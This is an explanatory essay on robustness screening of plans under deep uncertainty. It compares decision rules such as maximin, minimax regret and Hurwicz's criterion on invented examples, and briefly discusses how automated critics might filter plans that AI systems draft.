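# Does robustness screening reject ambitious plans?

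## Robustness tests for plans and the complaint that they favour caution

Robustness screening is the practice of accepting or rejecting plans by how they perform across many possible futures, rather than in the one future that forecasters think most likely. Planners use it for water supply, flood defences, transport and climate policy, where decisions have effects for decades. Critics, including some who work in the field, object that the tests favour small changes to present practice and reject plans whose benefits are uncertain but could be very large. The objection also applies to proposals to have AI systems draft large numbers of plans, because people or software would have to reject most of them.

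### Deep uncertainty

The standard way to choose between plans is to give each possible future a probability, work out how well each plan would do in each future, and pick the plan with the best average. This works when the probabilities are based on good records. For example, a dam engineer with a hundred years of river measurements can estimate how often great floods occur. But if the climate is changing and hydrologists disagree about how, past frequencies are no longer enough to determine the probability of future floods.

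Analysts call that predicament deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the founding text of the approach at the American research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its uncertain quantities, and how to value the outcomes. The dispute over ambitious plans is mostly about the first two.

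A single forecast can mislead badly under these conditions, as the American debate over terrorism insurance shows. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress guaranteed them against very large losses so that they would offer cover again. By 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether it cost or saved taxpayers money. The answer depended on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent this, assumed no compensation, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND's analysts varied compensation from nothing to the whole of the uninsured loss, along with 16 other uncertain quantities,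 and found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions. Although this is RAND's account of its own success, almost any assumption about compensation other than zero would have reversed the official answer.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

In Robust Decision Making, RAND's method for such cases, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of starting with a forecast and looking for the best plan to fit it, as they usually do.

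The people with a stake in the decision first list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they cannot control, and the models that connect actions to results. Analysts then simulate each proposed plan hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions on each run. The resulting set of futures, called the ensemble, is meant to be as varied as present knowledge allows, but it cannot include every possible future. *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), describes a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which there were too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm chose 1,611 to represent the rest.

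The analysts then search statistically for conditions that the bad runs have in common. They describe these conditions to the decision-makers, who may change the plan and have it tested again, or may judge that the available protection is not worth what they would have to give up for it.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, drew up a plan to raise groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, without considering climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency revisit the plan and tested it against 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200. Three conditions that each did little harm alone caused most of these failures when they occurred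 together: rainfall down by a tenth or more, less of that rain sinking into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency expected.

The agency then compared revisions to the plan. One kept the same early investments, but the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. This cut the failures to about 30. A second revision also added more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which cut them to 25. A larger package would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out, so the agency chose the second revision.

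### From a decision aid to a filter

In the water case, the analysis showed the managers where their plan was weak, and they fixed it rather than rejecting it. The method's developers like to present it this way. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the institute's current introduction to the field, describes tools that help people understand a problem together and find compromises, rather than prescribe a decision. Mogensen and Thorstad quote a similar disclaimer from 2006, that the method "does not determine the best strategy". They also point out that the same researchers recommend robustness, together with settling for results that are good enough, as particularly suitable standards for choice under deep uncertainty. It seems fair to judge that recommendation as advice about what to choose.

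The method rejects plans only when someone sets a pass mark, which specifies the result that counts as acceptable in a single future and the share of futures in which a plan must achieve it. The water agency fixed the acceptable result (costs less than 20 per cent over the estimate) but left the share to its own judgement. If its rules had required success in 90 per cent of futures, the agency would have had to reject the plan it adopted, which succeeded in 175 of 200 (87.5 per cent).

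Neither number comes from the method. Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures. Regret is the gap between a plan's outcome in a given future and the outcome of the best plan available in that future. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance on how small the regret must be, and presume that users must decide for themselves. So a complaint about robustness in general may really be about where a particular institution set its threshold.

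### What makes a plan ambitious

The status quo, meaning carrying on as now, is also an option, and its outcomes may be terrible in some futures. An incremental plan has outcomes close to those of the status quo in every future. An ambitious plan has a large expected gain over the status quo and outcomes that vary widely. An ambitious plan that would also change the system itself is transformative.

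Discussions of the subject often run together three properties that can come apart:

- **Large expected benefit.** A utility that loses a third of its water through leaking pipes can gain a great deal by mending them. The gain is large in nearly every future and the work is routine.
- **High variance.** A utility that puts its reserve fund into one speculative share has widely spread outcomes and no particular reason to expect a gain.
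- **Distance from present practice.** Moving a town off a flood plain is a drastic departure, and it narrows the range of things that can happen to the town.

A robustness test assesses how widely a plan's outcomes vary, and the plan's distance from present practice matters only through its effect on that spread. A plan further from present practice can have a narrower spread. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision-making to a range of climate-economy models and concludes that taking their disagreements seriously favours faster cuts in emissions. When continuing present practice is the risky option, the robust choice may be a large departure from it.

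In an early test of plans of different sizes, reported in the RAND book of 2003, Lempert and colleagues simulated 16 fixed strategies for sustainable development. Each added a set amount to the yearly rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls. Stay the Course added nothing, Slight Speed-Up added one percentage point everywhere, and Crash Effort added two points in rich countries and four in poor ones. By a measure of welfare that gave weight to the environment, Stay the Course and Slight Speed-Up both had overwhelming regret in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. Crash Effort did well in those futures but had a lot of regret in the ones where the problem would largely have solved itself. All 16 strategies failed badly in some futures, and the researchers got better results from adaptive strategies, which change course as evidence comes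 in. Both cautious and ambitious fixed strategies did poorly in the test, partly because regret counts a missed opportunity as a failure.

Crash Effort was certainly a big departure, but it is harder to say whether it was ambitious in the sense defined here. An expected gain is an average over futures weighted by their probabilities, which the parties lack under deep uncertainty. Anyone who says that a test has rejected a plan with a large expected benefit is therefore relying on at least rough probabilities, which a defender of the test may not accept.

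### The complaint

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that everyone accepts the probabilities. The figures below are invented, and the four futures are equally likely.

| Plan | Future A | Future B | Future C | Future D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Incremental plan | 53 | 52 | 43 | 24 | 43 |
| Ambitious plan | 180 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 75 |

A planning board passes any plan that scores at least 40 in three of the four futures. The status quo and the incremental plan pass, but the ambitious plan fails, despite having by far the best average. Rejecting it avoids a loss of 10 or 20 against the status quo if future C or D occurs, but forgoes a gain of 130 if future A occurs. In future A, the decision would be a false rejection, meaning the board turned down a plan that would have done good.

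Every filter rejects some good plans, but critics make the more serious charge that robustness screening does so systematically. An incremental plan stays close to the status quo, so it almost always passes when the pass mark is near what people already have. An ambitious plan has more widely spread outcomes, so some are likely to fall below the mark, and analysts are expected to look for the futures in which they do. The plan gets no extra credit for exceeding the mark, so the 180 in future A counts for no more than a 40 would. Experience doesn't correct the bias, because people see accepted plans go wrong but never see what the rejected ones would have achieved. On this view, the good plans that an institution rejects over many decisions will tend to be the ones with the most to offer.

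The argument depends heavily on where the pass mark is set. If the board asks for 60 in two of the four futures, only the ambitious plan passes.

Lempert and colleagues, who founded the method, accept part of the complaint. They acknowledge that robustness is not the only possible standard, and that people dissatisfied with their present state, such as entrepreneurs in pursuit of great wealth, may define failure as missing a fleeting chance. Such people care most about the few futures in which huge gains are possible. Lempert and colleagues expect most users of long-term policy analysis to be warier of losses than that, which is plausible for a water board but less obviously right for a research funder. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, makes a sharper criticism, that the choices are often too conservative. However, this criticism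 concerns one particular rule, maximin, which picks the plan with the best worst case.

Some evidence for the complaint also comes from practice. *Decision making for transformative change* (Few, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2023) reviewed 44 case studies of planners applying methods of this kind to infrastructure. Three quarters of the studies considered only actions that adjust quantities within the existing system. The review also cites Bloemen and colleagues' observation that plans from these methods tend to begin with incremental or protective measures and leave system-changing ones for later, when the money already spent makes it harder to switch. These findings suggest a bias towards caution, but they do not show that the tests wrongly reject ambitious plans, because a plan that nobody proposed was never tested. The narrow range of options may also reflect the caution of the agencies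 that commissioned the work.

### Plans that AI systems write

In 2023 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the open agency model, which divides the work of large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, into separate roles. Much writing on the risks of AI instead describes a single powerful agent that forms a plan and carries it out. In Drexler's model, generative models (systems that produce varied outputs in response to a prompt) draft many different plans, and separate critics help to select among them and guide their revision. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan as a series of bounded tasks, with budgets, schedules and performance checks. Very capable models could fill any of these roles. The model is attractive for safety because plans exist in readable form before anything acts on them, and because humans keep directing the process.

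Drexler expects the process to discard most of the drafts, but the model doesn't specify what standard the critics should apply. A robustness test is a natural candidate, since it doesn't require agreement on probabilities and can run without a human reading every draft. If the critics used one, the complaint about false rejection would apply to them too, and probably with more force. The California water agency had a handful of plans, and its managers could examine each plan's failures and repair them. With thousands of drafts, the first cut would have to be automatic, so a pass mark would replace that deliberation, and few people would ever look at the rejected plans. If the critics' verdicts also guided revision, the planning models might come to propose mainly what passes. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, which is a sensible precaution, but a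 plan to change a whole system is likely to be harder to explain than a plan to adjust it.

Quick drafting could also help ambitious plans. A planning model can produce a hundred versions of the same bold proposal, some with early checkpoints and ways to turn back, and one of those may pass where the original failed. It can just as easily produce a hundred bad plans with impressive forecasts, which the critics are meant to stop.

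## How the choice of decision rule settles the fate of an ambitious plan

Whether screening rejects an ambitious plan depends heavily on the rule used to turn the plan's many simulated outcomes into one verdict. Planners describe several such rules as tests of robustness, but for the same plans and futures, some rank the ambitious plan first and others rank it last.

### From outcomes to a verdict

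McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), compared eleven of these rules and showed that all of them follow the same three steps:

1. **Transform the performance.** Analysts keep each outcome as it is, convert it to regret, or mark it as a pass or a fail.
2. **Select the futures.** They keep the plan's worst future, its best, a few in between, or all of them.
3. **Aggregate.** If more than one number is left, they combine the numbers, for example by taking the mean.

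The example below has five futures whose probabilities nobody has agreed on. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Incremental | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Ambitious | 200 | 150 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

The incremental plan beats the status quo in every future, so the status quo is dominated. A plan is dominated if some alternative matches it in every future and beats it in at least one, and decision theorists agree that nobody should choose such a plan. The hard part, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), is choosing among the plans that remain. Here those are the incremental plan and the ambitious one.

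In the formulas, f(x, s) is the outcome of plan x in future s, b(s) is the best outcome of any listed plan in future s, and n is the number of futures. The mean and standard deviation of a plan's outcomes are μ and σ. The last column gives the level of risk aversion that McPhail and colleagues assign to each rule, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Rule | Score of plan x | Status quo | Incremental | Ambitious | Risk aversion |
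|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | minₛ f(x, s) | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | α minₛ f(x, s) + (1 − α) maxₛ f(x, s) | 35 | 45 | 105 | 1 to 5 |
| Equal-weight mean | (1/n) Σₛ f(x, s) | 44 | 52 | 98 | 3 |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | maxₛ [b(s) − f(x, s)] | 150 | 145 | 20 | 5 |
| Mean-variance | (μ + 1) / (σ + 1) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Domain criterion, threshold 45 | share of futures with f(x, s) ≥ 45 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1 to 5 |
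| Domain criterion, threshold 70 | share of futures with f(x, s) ≥ 70 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 to 5 |

### Worst outcomes and worst regrets

Under maximin, only future 5 matters, because all three plans do worst there. The incremental plan wins with 30. Raising the ambitious plan's 200 in future 1 to 2,000 would not change the result. In some problems, maximin keeps the same choice whatever evidence comes in.

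Minimax regret also depends only on each plan's worst case, but it first converts outcomes to regret. The incremental plan scores 55 in future 1, where 200 was available, so its regret there is 145. The ambitious plan has no regret in futures 1 to 3 and a regret of 20 in each of the others, so it wins easily. People sometimes confuse the two rules, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

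Minimax regret compares the largest gain that a cautious plan would miss with the largest loss that a bold one would cause, so it can favour either. If the ambitious plan lost 120 in future 5 instead of gaining 10, its largest regret would be 150 and the incremental plan would win, even though the ambitious plan would still have by far the highest mean (72 against 52).

The choice of rule made a large difference in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. The researchers took 100 versions of climate-economy models, worked out the best policy for each, and tested every policy against every version. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximised the expected result with all 100 versions treated as equally likely. The earlier date came from the models' finding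 that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little. This is only partial evidence that regret helps ambitious plans, because the chosen policy won by avoiding severe damage rather than by offering a chance of a large gain. Its range of results is narrow, with peak warming of 1.8 to 2.6°C, against 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies.

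The verdict also depends on how seriously analysts take each future. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each future a number between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list of futures to consider. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. Analysts then weight the results in each future by its number. They argue that if a rule selects the plan that is best in some future, it should still select that plan when that future's number goes up. Dominitz and Manski prove that the weighted mean and weighted minimax regret always meet this condition, and find that weighted maximin often breaks it or another basic requirement.

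In the five-future example, if analysts doubt future 1 and give it a weight of 0.1, the incremental plan's score there falls from 55 to 5.5. This becomes its worst score, while the ambitious plan's worst is still 10. Maximin now selects the ambitious plan, which is an odd result because the future that analysts doubt is the one where that plan does best. Minimax regret gives more sensible results. It still favours the ambitious plan if only future 1 is in doubt, but if futures 1, 2 and 3 all get a weight of 0.1, the incremental plan's largest regret falls to 14.5 and it wins. The minimax regret case for an ambitious plan therefore depends on how good the reasons are for taking its favourable futures seriously.

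### Hurwicz's compromise

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces a compromise between optimism and pessimism to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. The decision-maker gives the worst outcome a weight of α and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α. The rule is maximin when α is 1, and only the best outcome counts when α is 0.

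The ambitious plan scores 200 − 190α and the incremental plan 60 − 30α, where α is the weight on the worst case. The scores are equal when α is 0.875, so a decision-maker using this rule would reject the ambitious plan only if α were higher than that, which is rather extreme pessimism.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because outcomes between the best and the worst don't affect the score. If the ambitious plan's outcome were 10 in every future except the first, its mean would be 48, against the incremental plan's 52, yet its Hurwicz score would be unchanged. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar objection to a version of the rule that uses sets of probabilities. They think it gives the most extreme views too much influence, and that a policy should get credit for also doing well under moderate assumptions.

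### Averages and the penalty for spread

The equal-weight mean, which McPhail and colleagues list as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, uses every outcome and favours the ambitious plan by 98 to 52. But assigning equal weights is a probability judgement of the kind that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. The result also depends on how many favourable and unfavourable futures are on the list.

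Many planners want results that are both good on average and dependable, so they penalise spread. The rule in the table does this with a ratio similar to an engineer's signal-to-noise ratio. It adds 1 to both the mean and the standard deviation, so that values near zero don't cause problems, and then divides the first by the second. Under this rule, the ambitious plan ranks last by a wide margin.

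Variance, the square of the standard deviation, increases with distance from the mean in either direction. The ambitious plan's best outcome, 200, is 102 above its mean and accounts for 43 per cent of its variance. Its worst, 10, is 88 below and accounts for 32 per cent. A rule that penalises spread therefore penalises the plan more for its best outcome than for its worst.

Under the signal-to-noise rule, a plan's score can rise when its outcomes get worse. For example, a plan that yields 40 in each of the first four futures and 10 in the fifth is ten points worse than the status quo in every future, and the ambitious plan matches or beats it in every future. Yet it scores 2.7 against the ambitious plan's 1.4, because its outcomes vary little. This breaks the requirement to avoid dominated plans, which seems a good reason not to use the rule alone to screen ambitious proposals. McPhail and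 colleagues note that the rule treats good and bad deviations alike and that a better set of outcomes does not always raise the score. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2015) used several rules to design a flood plan for a fictitious Dutch river. In their initial results, the signal-to-noise rule produced very risk-averse plans.

The ranking of the two plans depends on how analysts combine the mean and the standard deviation. If they subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean instead of dividing, the ambitious plan stays ahead of the incremental one until the multiple reaches about 0.79.

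Another repair is to count only bad deviations. One rule in McPhail and colleagues' comparison adds up how far a plan's outcomes fall below its own median. The ambitious plan's outcomes of 200 and 150 no longer count against it, but it still does worst because its outcomes of 40 and 10 are far below its median of 90. Its shortfalls total 130, against 25 for the incremental plan and 30 for the status quo. Raising its outcome in future 3 from 90 to 120 would make its score worse, because the median would rise too. Kwakkel and Haasnoot prefer to report the average and the spread separately, so that decision-makers can see what they would give up in one to improve the other. This seems more honest, although someone still has to make the choice.

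### A high bar can favour the bolder plan

The domain criterion, which scores plans against a threshold, is a simplified form of a rule that the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. The ambitious plan ranks last with a threshold of 45 and first with a threshold of 70. It ranks first without a tie at every threshold above 55, up to 200, but at no threshold of 55 or below.

McPhail and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which a very high threshold makes the rule very risk-averse. Their account is reasonable for a city's water supply, where only the most dependable system can meet a high threshold in dry years. It fails when the plans differ greatly in spread, because then only the plan with widely spread outcomes ever reaches the threshold. A board that sets a high threshold because it considers present conditions unacceptable will therefore end up approving risky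 plans.

McPhail and colleagues' risk-aversion ratings are a poor guide to whether a rule will reject an ambitious plan, because they depend mainly on which futures the rule uses (the second of the three steps). Maximin and minimax regret both get the top rating because each uses a single worst case, yet they lead to opposite verdicts in the example. The mean and the mean-variance rule use all futures and share a middling rating, but they also lead to different verdicts. McPhail and colleagues warn that the ratings are "subjective" and only for illustration.

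Their advice on matching the rule to the decision is more useful. They recommend a threshold when a system must meet a hard limit, as when a city must not run out of water, and suggest regret when people worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. When failure does little harm, as in restoring a stream on a fixed budget, they suggest using the outcomes as they are and focusing less on the extremes. By this standard, it would be a mistake to apply maximin to a portfolio of small research grants, or to use the plain mean to approve a change to a city's only water source.

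### Why "good enough" rather than best?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask why robustness should go together with satisficing, which means settling for results that are good enough. Starr's original rule shows that the two need not go together. It considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, gives each assignment equal weight, and selects the plan that has the highest expected outcome under the largest share of them, so a plan gets no credit for being merely satisfactory.

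The ambitious plan has the highest expected outcome under about 97 per cent of all probability assignments to the five futures, so Starr's original rule selects it by a wide margin. But the simplified rule that goes by the same name, with a threshold of 45, ranks it last.

Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for a justification of satisficing. They treat each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's rule then resembles plurality voting, in which everyone votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable.

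Plurality voting has the well-known fault that similar options can split the vote. In an example from Mogensen and Thorstad, 60 per cent of voters favour a combined carbon tax and subsidy over a tax alone, and the combined policy wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters split 30 to 30 and the tax wins with 40. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions, and the tax would lose. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote splitting matters even more for plans than for politicians, because analysts can divide any policy into as many variants as they like.

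An AI system that drafts plans could easily cause the same problem. Suppose it submits a hundred near-identical versions of the ambitious plan, and each is best in an equal share of the assignments. Each version is then best in just under 1 per cent of them, and the incremental plan wins with just under 3 per cent.

Approval voting avoids the fault only if the standard of acceptability stays fixed when the list of plans changes. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual practice of defining "good enough" by regret, which depends on what else is on the list. Minimax regret has the same weakness. In the example, an emergency plan that yields 180 in future 5 and nothing in any other future would be a bad plan by almost any standard, with a largest regret of 200. But adding it to the list would raise the best available outcome in future 5, so the ambitious plan's largest regret would rise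 from 20 to 170. The incremental plan would then rank first with 150, and even the status quo, with 160, would beat the ambitious plan. Approval voting with a fixed threshold of 70 would still rank the ambitious plan first.

Because regret depends on which plans are listed, it can also hide a missed opportunity. If nobody had proposed the ambitious plan, the incremental plan would have had no regret in any future.

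Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed standard suits global catastrophes better than regret does. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but nobody would call the outcome satisfactory. In favor of regret, they cite the argument by Lempert and colleagues that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. That concern is real for officials who have to defend their choices, but weaker for the people who live with the results.

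Mogensen and Thorstad largely concede the limits of the voting argument. Counting the share of futures in which a plan is acceptable seems to treat the futures as equally probable, and they find this objection hard to escape because exactly one of the futures will occur. They also think approval voting is better than plurality voting but not necessarily better than other voting methods that need no threshold, and they call this the strongest obstacle to their case. A further difficulty for ambitious plans is that the argument supports having a fixed threshold but does not indicate where to put it.

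### How often the rules disagree in practice

An example designed to make decision rules disagree may exaggerate the problem. McPhail and colleagues tested their eleven rules on three realistic sets of plans and counted how often two rules ranked a pair of plans in the same order. The sets were 72 options for water supply in southern Adelaide, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for an invented stretch of the Rhine. Together they had five performance measures.

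The decision rules often agreed on how to rank a pair of options. The equal-weight mean and minimax regret ranked 89 to 100 per cent of pairs the same way, depending on the measure, and the mean and the mean-variance rule agreed on 95 to 100 per cent. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89 to 98 per cent of pairs for four of the five measures, but on only 46 per cent in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options failed to meet demand in every year of the worst future, so maximin scored them equally.

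These figures should reassure a water agency more than an institution considering an ambitious plan. McPhail and colleagues explain that rules tend to agree when one plan consistently outperforms another across the futures. Alternative settings for the same lake may well do better or worse in the same futures. But whether an ambitious plan outperforms an incremental one typically depends on the future, and the choice of rule matters most in such cases.

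### Doing well by several rules at once

Theory does not single out one rule as correct. Mathematicians have compared the rules by their formal properties since at least 1951, when Milnor studied them for RAND in *Games Against Nature*. Different sets of reasonable-looking requirements lead to different rules, and no rule can satisfy all of the requirements.

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measured how much a seller loses by committing to the wrong decision rule. The seller must set a price, or draw one at random from several, without knowing how much buyers value the product. The paper compares three rules: maximin, minimax regret, and maximin ratio, under which the seller tries to secure the largest possible fraction of the revenue that full knowledge would have brought.

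Pricing schemes tuned to one rule often did badly when judged by another. When the seller knew the average valuation and an upper limit, the scheme with the smallest worst-case regret could bring in as little as 45 per cent of the best achievable worst-case revenue. The scheme with the best worst-case revenue could have a worst-case regret about 1.7 times the minimum. But Anunrojwong and colleagues also designed schemes for all three rules together. With the same information, these always achieved at least 92 per cent of the best possible result on each rule, while no scheme tuned to a single rule could guarantee more than 68 per cent. When the seller had less information, knowing the median valuation instead of the average, the combined scheme could guarantee only 61 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the best single-rule scheme.

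Even for single-rule designs, the rules do not always conflict. *Procurement without Priors* (2025), on purchasing without a reliable estimate of costs, reports that changing the robustness rule led to very similar recommendations.

It is uncertain how far the pricing result carries over to public plans. A seller can adjust a price by a penny or mix several prices, while a planning board often has a short list of fixed proposals. In the five-future example, none of the three plans does well by both maximin and minimax regret. But if the board could spend half its budget on the ambitious plan and half on the incremental one, and receive half the benefits of each, the outcomes would be 127.5, 102.5, 75, 50 and 20. The worst case would be no worse than under the status quo, the mean would be 75, and the largest regret would be half that of the incremental plan. The combination would also tie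 for first under the domain criterion at both thresholds, 45 and 70. A research funder can often divide its budget this way, but for a city deciding whether to move off a flood plain, half a relocation may bring much less than half the benefit.

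## When worst-case reasoning keeps the status quo whatever the evidence

In the five-future example, the incremental plan was the maximin choice however good the ambitious plan's best outcome was. In a wide class of decisions, a planner who follows maximin can also keep the status quo whatever the data show, even when they strongly favour an ambitious plan, and no other rule will have a better worst case.

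### A policy whose effect the data only bound

Suppose a government is considering a policy that raised welfare by 40 points in a neighbouring country. Because the two countries differ, the government's analysts will assume only that the effect at home is within 50 points of the effect next door, so it could be anything from −10 to 90. A larger trial next door would measure the 40 more precisely, but it would not narrow the margin of 50, which comes from those differences. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data leave a range of possible effects.

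Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, analyse choices of this kind. The planner chooses a fraction a of the population to receive the new policy, from 0 (keep the status quo) to 1 (adopt it for everyone). If θ stands for the true state of the world, which the planner does not know, welfare is

W(a, θ) = a·W(1, θ) + (1 − a)·W(0, θ).

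The gain from full adoption is g(θ) = W(1, θ) − W(0, θ), which is positive in some states and negative in others. The planner sees estimates that contain random error and follows a decision rule that assigns a fraction to each possible set of estimates. A rule's score in a given state is its average welfare over all the estimates the state could produce.

The one requirement that nearly all decision theorists accept, avoiding dominated options, does not narrow the planner's choice here. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data leave open whether the policy helps or harms, no decision rule is dominated, not even one that adopts the policy when the estimates are very negative. The planner therefore needs a further criterion, such as maximin or minimax regret, and these two lead to very different advice.

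### The theorem and its condition

Their theorem on maximin requires at least one state in which the new policy brings no gain, and one further condition:

lowest W(0, θ) over all states = lowest W(0, θ) over the states where g(θ) ≤ 0.

If the status quo's worst outcome occurs in a state where the new policy would not help, never adopting the policy is maximin-optimal, regardless of the data.

In states where the new policy brings no gain, no decision rule can do better than the status quo, because giving the policy to anyone cannot raise welfare. Any rule's worst case is therefore no better than the status quo's worst outcome in those states. By the condition, that is also the status quo's worst outcome in any state, which is the worst case of never adopting. So no rule can have a better worst case than never adopting.

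The condition holds when the planner knows how well the status quo performs, because its outcome is then the same in every state. The economist Charles Manski proved the result for that case in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), which studies planners who choose treatments using data from a randomised experiment. His version is in one way more striking, because a large enough trial would show which treatment was better, yet maximin would keep the status quo regardless of the result.

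In an invented example, a familiar treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and nobody knows how many a new one cures. A hospital proposes to adopt the new treatment only if it cures all 20 patients in a trial. If the new treatment is worse, a lucky trial could still lead the hospital to adopt it, but this possibility lowers the expected cure rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point. If the new treatment cures 99 per cent of patients, the hospital has an 82 per cent chance of adopting it, and the expected cure rate rises by about 40 percentage points. A hospital using maximin would still reject this plan, because its worst case is slightly below the 50 per cent guaranteed by never adopting the new treatment.

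The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection in 1951, before the theorem was proved. He complained that the worst-case rule was "ultra-pessimistic", and that in some problems its user would keep acting as if in complete ignorance, however much relevant experiment they did. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the concern about maximin back to him.

The theorem shows that never adopting is optimal, but other rules may be optimal too. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if the status quo and the new policy could both turn out arbitrarily badly, then typically every rule is maximin-optimal. In that case, a planner needs some other reason to keep the status quo.

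The theorem also assumes that evidence is a noisy signal that never rules out any state. In the five-future example, maximin would switch to the ambitious plan if hydrologists could rule out futures 4 and 5. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of worst-case methods for economists, Opocher (2026) acknowledges that the worst cases behind many of the formal results are implausible in practice. Opocher suggests, as one remedy, recalculating the worst case after the data arrive, using only the possibilities that remain. This seems sensible, but ordinary random error leaves every state possible in the strict sense. Someone would have to decide how improbable a state must become before the analysts drop it, which brings back some of the probability judgements that maximin was supposed to avoid.

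### Plans that help when the status quo does worst

In the five-future example, the status quo yields 50 in each of the first four futures and 20 in the fifth. The ambitious plan yields less than the status quo in future 4 (40) and future 5 (10). The status quo's worst outcome therefore falls in a future where the ambitious plan would not help, so the condition holds, and maximin keeps the status quo in a choice between the two.

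Suppose the ambitious plan scored 45 in future 5 instead of 10. It would then help in every future except future 4, where the status quo scores 50, well above its worst case, so the condition fails. The ambitious plan's worst case is now 40, against 20 for the status quo and 30 for the incremental plan, so maximin selects it. If the government could adopt the plan for part of the population, maximin would select adoption for six-sevenths, which raises the worst case to about 41. The plan is as ambitious as before, and its outcomes are still widely spread.

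The formal complaint therefore applies only to plans that do nothing for people in the futures where present practice does worst, not to ambitious plans in general. Moving a town off a flood plain helps mainly in the futures with the worst floods, so maximin may well favour it. A programme of basic research might help mostly in futures that would have gone fairly well anyway, and maximin would then reject it however large the benefit.

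### What minimax regret does with the same bounds

In the neighbouring-country example, we can set welfare under the status quo at zero. The policy's effect could be −10, so maximin rejects it no matter how high the upper bound is.

Minimax regret uses both bounds. Let L be the lower bound on the effect (a negative number), U the upper bound, and a the fraction of the population that receives the policy.

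- If the policy turns out to help, the planner regrets having left out the fraction 1 − a. This regret is at most (1 − a)U.
- If the policy turns out to harm, the planner regrets having included the fraction a. This regret is at most −aL.

Raising a reduces the largest regret from leaving people out and increases the largest regret from including them. The greater of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

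(1 − a)U = −aL, which gives a = U/(U − L).

With L = −10 and U = 90, the government should give the policy to 90 per cent of the population. Its regret is then at most 9 points, which is a tenth of 90 if the policy works as well as it could, and nine-tenths of 10 if it does as much harm as it could.

If the government must adopt the policy for everyone or for nobody, the largest regret is 10 for adopting and 90 for refusing, so it should adopt. Dividing the population lowers the largest regret only from 10 to 9. Dividing helps much more when the bounds are evenly matched. If the effect is between −50 and 50, adopting for everyone and adopting for nobody both have a largest regret of 50, and adopting for half the population cuts it to 25. Partial adoption is therefore most useful for policies that could do about as much harm as good. When a plan's possible gain far exceeds its possible loss,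 the minimax-regret choice is close to full adoption.

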